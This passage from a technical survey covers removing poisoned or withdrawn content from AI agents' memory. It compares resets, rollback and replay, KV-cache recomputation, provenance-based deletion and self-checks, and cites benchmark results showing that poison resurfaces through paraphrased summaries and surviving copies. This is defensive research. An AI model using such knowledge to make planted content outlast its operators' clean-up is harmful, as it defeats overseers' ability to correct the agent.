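An operator who cannot write to the memory directly may still be able to clear it through the inputs. A single input of 3 would flip the same neuron from a false −0.9575 to 0.9575. But the neuron would end up at 0.9575 whatever it had held before, so the operator would only be replacing the false bit with an arbitrary one. Any other strong input would also set the bit one way or the other.

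Strong inputs can fail to clear a larger network if they miss some neurons or nearly cancel out in them, as Ceni and colleagues point out. Leaky neurons also clear slowly. With a leaking rate of 0.1, each neuron keeps 90% of its old state at every step, however strong the input, so removing 99% of an error takes 44 steps. Clipping the inputs protects the one-bit memory from an attacker, but it would also keep the operator from flipping the memory back.

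### Errors that return after a reset

In the earlier example where the agent and environment together sustain an error (g = 0.05), wiping only the agent's memory hardly helped, because the environment restored most of the error. If a backup controller that doesn't use the agent's memory instead takes over for 30 steps, the environment's error shrinks by a tenth at every step. When the agent takes control again, its memory error settles at about 0.007 instead of 0.139.

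A saved note can restore an error in the same way, because the agent reads it again after the reset. Wang also warns that tool registrations and event subscriptions can outlast a session. In Wang's tests, a hard reset reduced the drift in an agent's behaviour by 33.4%, and the best of six remedies reduced it by 47.2%. Each figure comes from nine trials, so the ranking is uncertain.

### Returning to a saved state

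Rollback keeps more useful memory than a reset, provided the saved state is older than the poisoning. For example, if a false observation enters the one-number memory with a = 0.99 at step 100 and an alarm goes off at step 150, 61% of the error remains at the alarm. If the operator restores the state from step 120 and replays the inputs since then, the memory at step 150 still contains 61% of the error, because the saved state held 82% of it and the replay repeats the same decay. Restoring the state from step 99 and replaying steps 100 to 150 with the true observation removes the error completely. The operator therefore has to estimate when the poisoning began, which may be long before the alarm.

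*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes a recovery system for drones and rovers that allows for this delay. The system records estimates of the vehicle's position, speed and orientation in successive time windows. After an alarm, it discards the current window, goes back to the previous one, and uses a model of the vehicle's motion to calculate from there where the vehicle should be now. It does this only for the sensors it flags as under attack and keeps using the others.

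The researchers chose windows long enough for the detector to notice even a slow attack within one window's length of its start. When the alarm sounds, however, only the start of the previous window is certain to be clean, because the attack may have begun before that window ended. With 10-second windows and a detection delay of 4 seconds, an attack that starts at second 8 sets off the alarm at second 12, so the observations from the last two seconds of the previous window are already false.

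With the system, the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination, without crashing or stalling, in 93% of cases. Discarding good information can also be dangerous. Dash and colleagues tested an earlier method that ignores every sensor after an alarm. In a flight with false GPS and accelerometer readings, it made a drone climb to 18 metres instead of 10 and later land 15 metres from its target.

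### Replaying a language-model agent's session

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, applied rollback to language-model agents. They compared each agent with a twin that had never seen the unwanted content. Suppose the content arrived at step τ and the agent is now at step T. The two runs are identical before τ, so the operator can keep those steps, but every step from τ onward may depend on the content. Yao and colleagues proved that an exact remedy must recompute T − τ + 1 steps in the worst case. With the step counts from the one-number example, that is 51 steps, compared with 150 for starting over.

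They then tested several remedies on three sets of tasks. The table shows how often the content resurfaced in an answer, a tool call or a new note, and how far the agent's tool use differed from its twin's (0 means no difference).

| Remedy | Content resurfaced | Difference in tool use | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the stored note | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
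| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Delete the source, keep what the agent derived from it | 39–94% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Delete the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0.22 | 36 |
| Roll back and replay | 0% | 0 | 133 |
| Start over without the content | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |

Deleting the stored note had no effect because the agent had already used the content in its current session. Telling the agent to forget the content appeared to work on one set of tasks, but only because the test question could be answered without it. When the researchers asked six different questions, the content reappeared in every test on all three sets.

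Replay works only if the later inputs would have been the same without the unwanted content. It cannot unsend the agent's emails or show what a user would have written after a different answer. The ninefold saving over starting again also depends on the test sessions, in which the researchers knew that half of the later turns were unrelated to the content.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

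### Recomputing the cache from clean text

For a transformer, rollback means cutting off the KV cache just before the poisoned input and recomputing the later entries. When Yao and colleagues removed only the input's entries, the content still resurfaced in 13 to 93% of tests because later entries carried traces of it. The agent's tool use also differed more from its twin's than it did with no remedy.

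The cache-swap test by Dobre and colleagues suggests that recomputing the full cache can remove the poison, since their attack never succeeded with an entirely clean cache. But if the text itself contains the poison, recomputing the cache will reintroduce it.

Yao and colleagues tested deletion and replay on a preference that a user had withdrawn. The agent chose between two similar providers, one of which the old preference ruled out. The clean twin avoided that provider 32% of the time, and the contaminated agent always did. The researchers deleted the preference's exact wording from the transcript and rebuilt the session, but the agent still avoided the provider every time because it had paraphrased the preference in its summary. Adding the provider's name to the list of words to delete lowered the rate to 35%. Replay lowered it to 32% without such a list because the agent wrote a new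 summary.

The agent never stated the preference in any of these tests, so a search of its answers would have found nothing wrong.

### Deleting notes and everything derived from them

A single note can leave copies in many places. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, memory stores it shares with other agents, and audit records.

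In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent reveals deleted information when one copy survives. They gave an agent a secret code, stored a summary that repeated it, and deleted the original message. A single question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and never from a matched agent that had not received the code. The summary copied the message word for word, so the test measures how readily a model uses a surviving copy, but not how often real systems leave one.

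Deleting every summary that drew on the message, or rebuilding it from the remaining records, reduced recovery to zero. A filter that stopped the agent from writing the code again did not change recovery. In another test, the memory held only the parts of a code and a rule for joining them. Three models still reconstructed the full code in 62 to 99% of cases, so searching the memory for the exact code would not have been enough.

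To find all the copies, a system needs provenance, a record of which items it used to produce which others. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) tracks these links between messages in conversations. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses them to withdraw everything derived from a bad record, rebuild what it can from other sources, and return only the items that pass a check. Six ordinary memory systems left 69.8 to 94.3% of the affected items in use, while MEMOREPAIR left none. Its design guarantees this only if the provenance is complete. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that the completeness of a rollback is measured only over the derived items somebody has discovered.

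Deletion can also destroy a lot of useful memory. After a deletion, MEMOREPAIR could restore only 22.4% of the items it tried to repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. When the researchers supplied a corrected record instead, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%. An operator who knows the truth should therefore replace a false note rather than just delete it.

Asking an agent to clean its own memory gives mixed results. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 combinations of model, memory system and agent framework, without telling the agents which memory was false. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases and kept all the required harmless memories in 62.5%, but they did both in only 56.1%. With the same model (GPT-5.5) and memory system, agents did both in 93.3% of cases in one framework and 24.0% in another.

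A score for clearing memory should therefore count what the agent keeps as well as what it removes. PurgeBench, a test in *memorywire* (2026), combines how much poison is removed, how much useful memory is kept and how well the memory resists the poison's return. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. Provenance and rollback worked best, while a detector that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036 because the false memories sounded plausible.

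### Letting the model check itself

A self-check tries to catch contaminated answers without changing the memory. Wang found that self-checks reduced contamination more consistently when the checker couldn't see the contaminated conversation. When models reviewed their answers within that conversation, the effect ranged from a 45% reduction in contamination to a 14% increase. When a separate call to the same model checked the answer without the conversation, contamination fell in all eight models tested, by 20 to 79%, with a median of 36.5%.

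With only 20 runs per model, the individual figures are imprecise. GPT-4o-mini's 50% reduction, for example, was a drop from ten contaminated answers to five. Checking against outside reference answers worked better, with reductions of 50 to 100%, but an overseer will often have no such answers. Even a successful self-check leaves the false content in memory, so the agent has to repeat the check for every later answer.

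### The overseer's record

A report that an agent has recovered should include a record that lets others judge the claim. The following table shows such a record for an imaginary warehouse robot.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Memory stores covered | Network state, saved notes and shared files, but not the audit log |
| Perturbations tried | 300 random false readings, 50 chosen by an optimiser and 20 frozen camera images |
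| Tolerance | Action probabilities within 0.02 of the clean twin's |
| Horizon | 1,000 steps, with delayed-cue tests after 10, 100 and 1,000 |
| Distribution of recovery times | Median 20 steps, 95th percentile 64, longest 410 |
| Runs that never recovered | 4 of 370, all with readings chosen by the optimiser |
| Repeat test after clearing | All 4 runs within tolerance after rollback; 46 of 50 useful notes kept |

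The entry on memory stores should also name any stores that nobody tested, since a copy of the poisoned observation in one of them could undo the clearing. For anything the operator deleted, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording what triggered the deletion, the evidence against the deleted item, the claims and actions that item affected, and the steps taken to recover.

The repeat test should use the same false observations and delayed cues as the original, and compare the cleared agent with a twin that was never exposed. Without the twin, an overseer in the provider test might have mistaken the normal avoidance rate of 32% for remaining contamination. The overseer should also read some raw answers. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, the scoring program counted no recovered codes for two models, although about three quarters of their replies contained the code in a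 format it did not recognise.

The operator should run a final round of tests after the agent has done some more work, because a missed copy may not have been triggered earlier.
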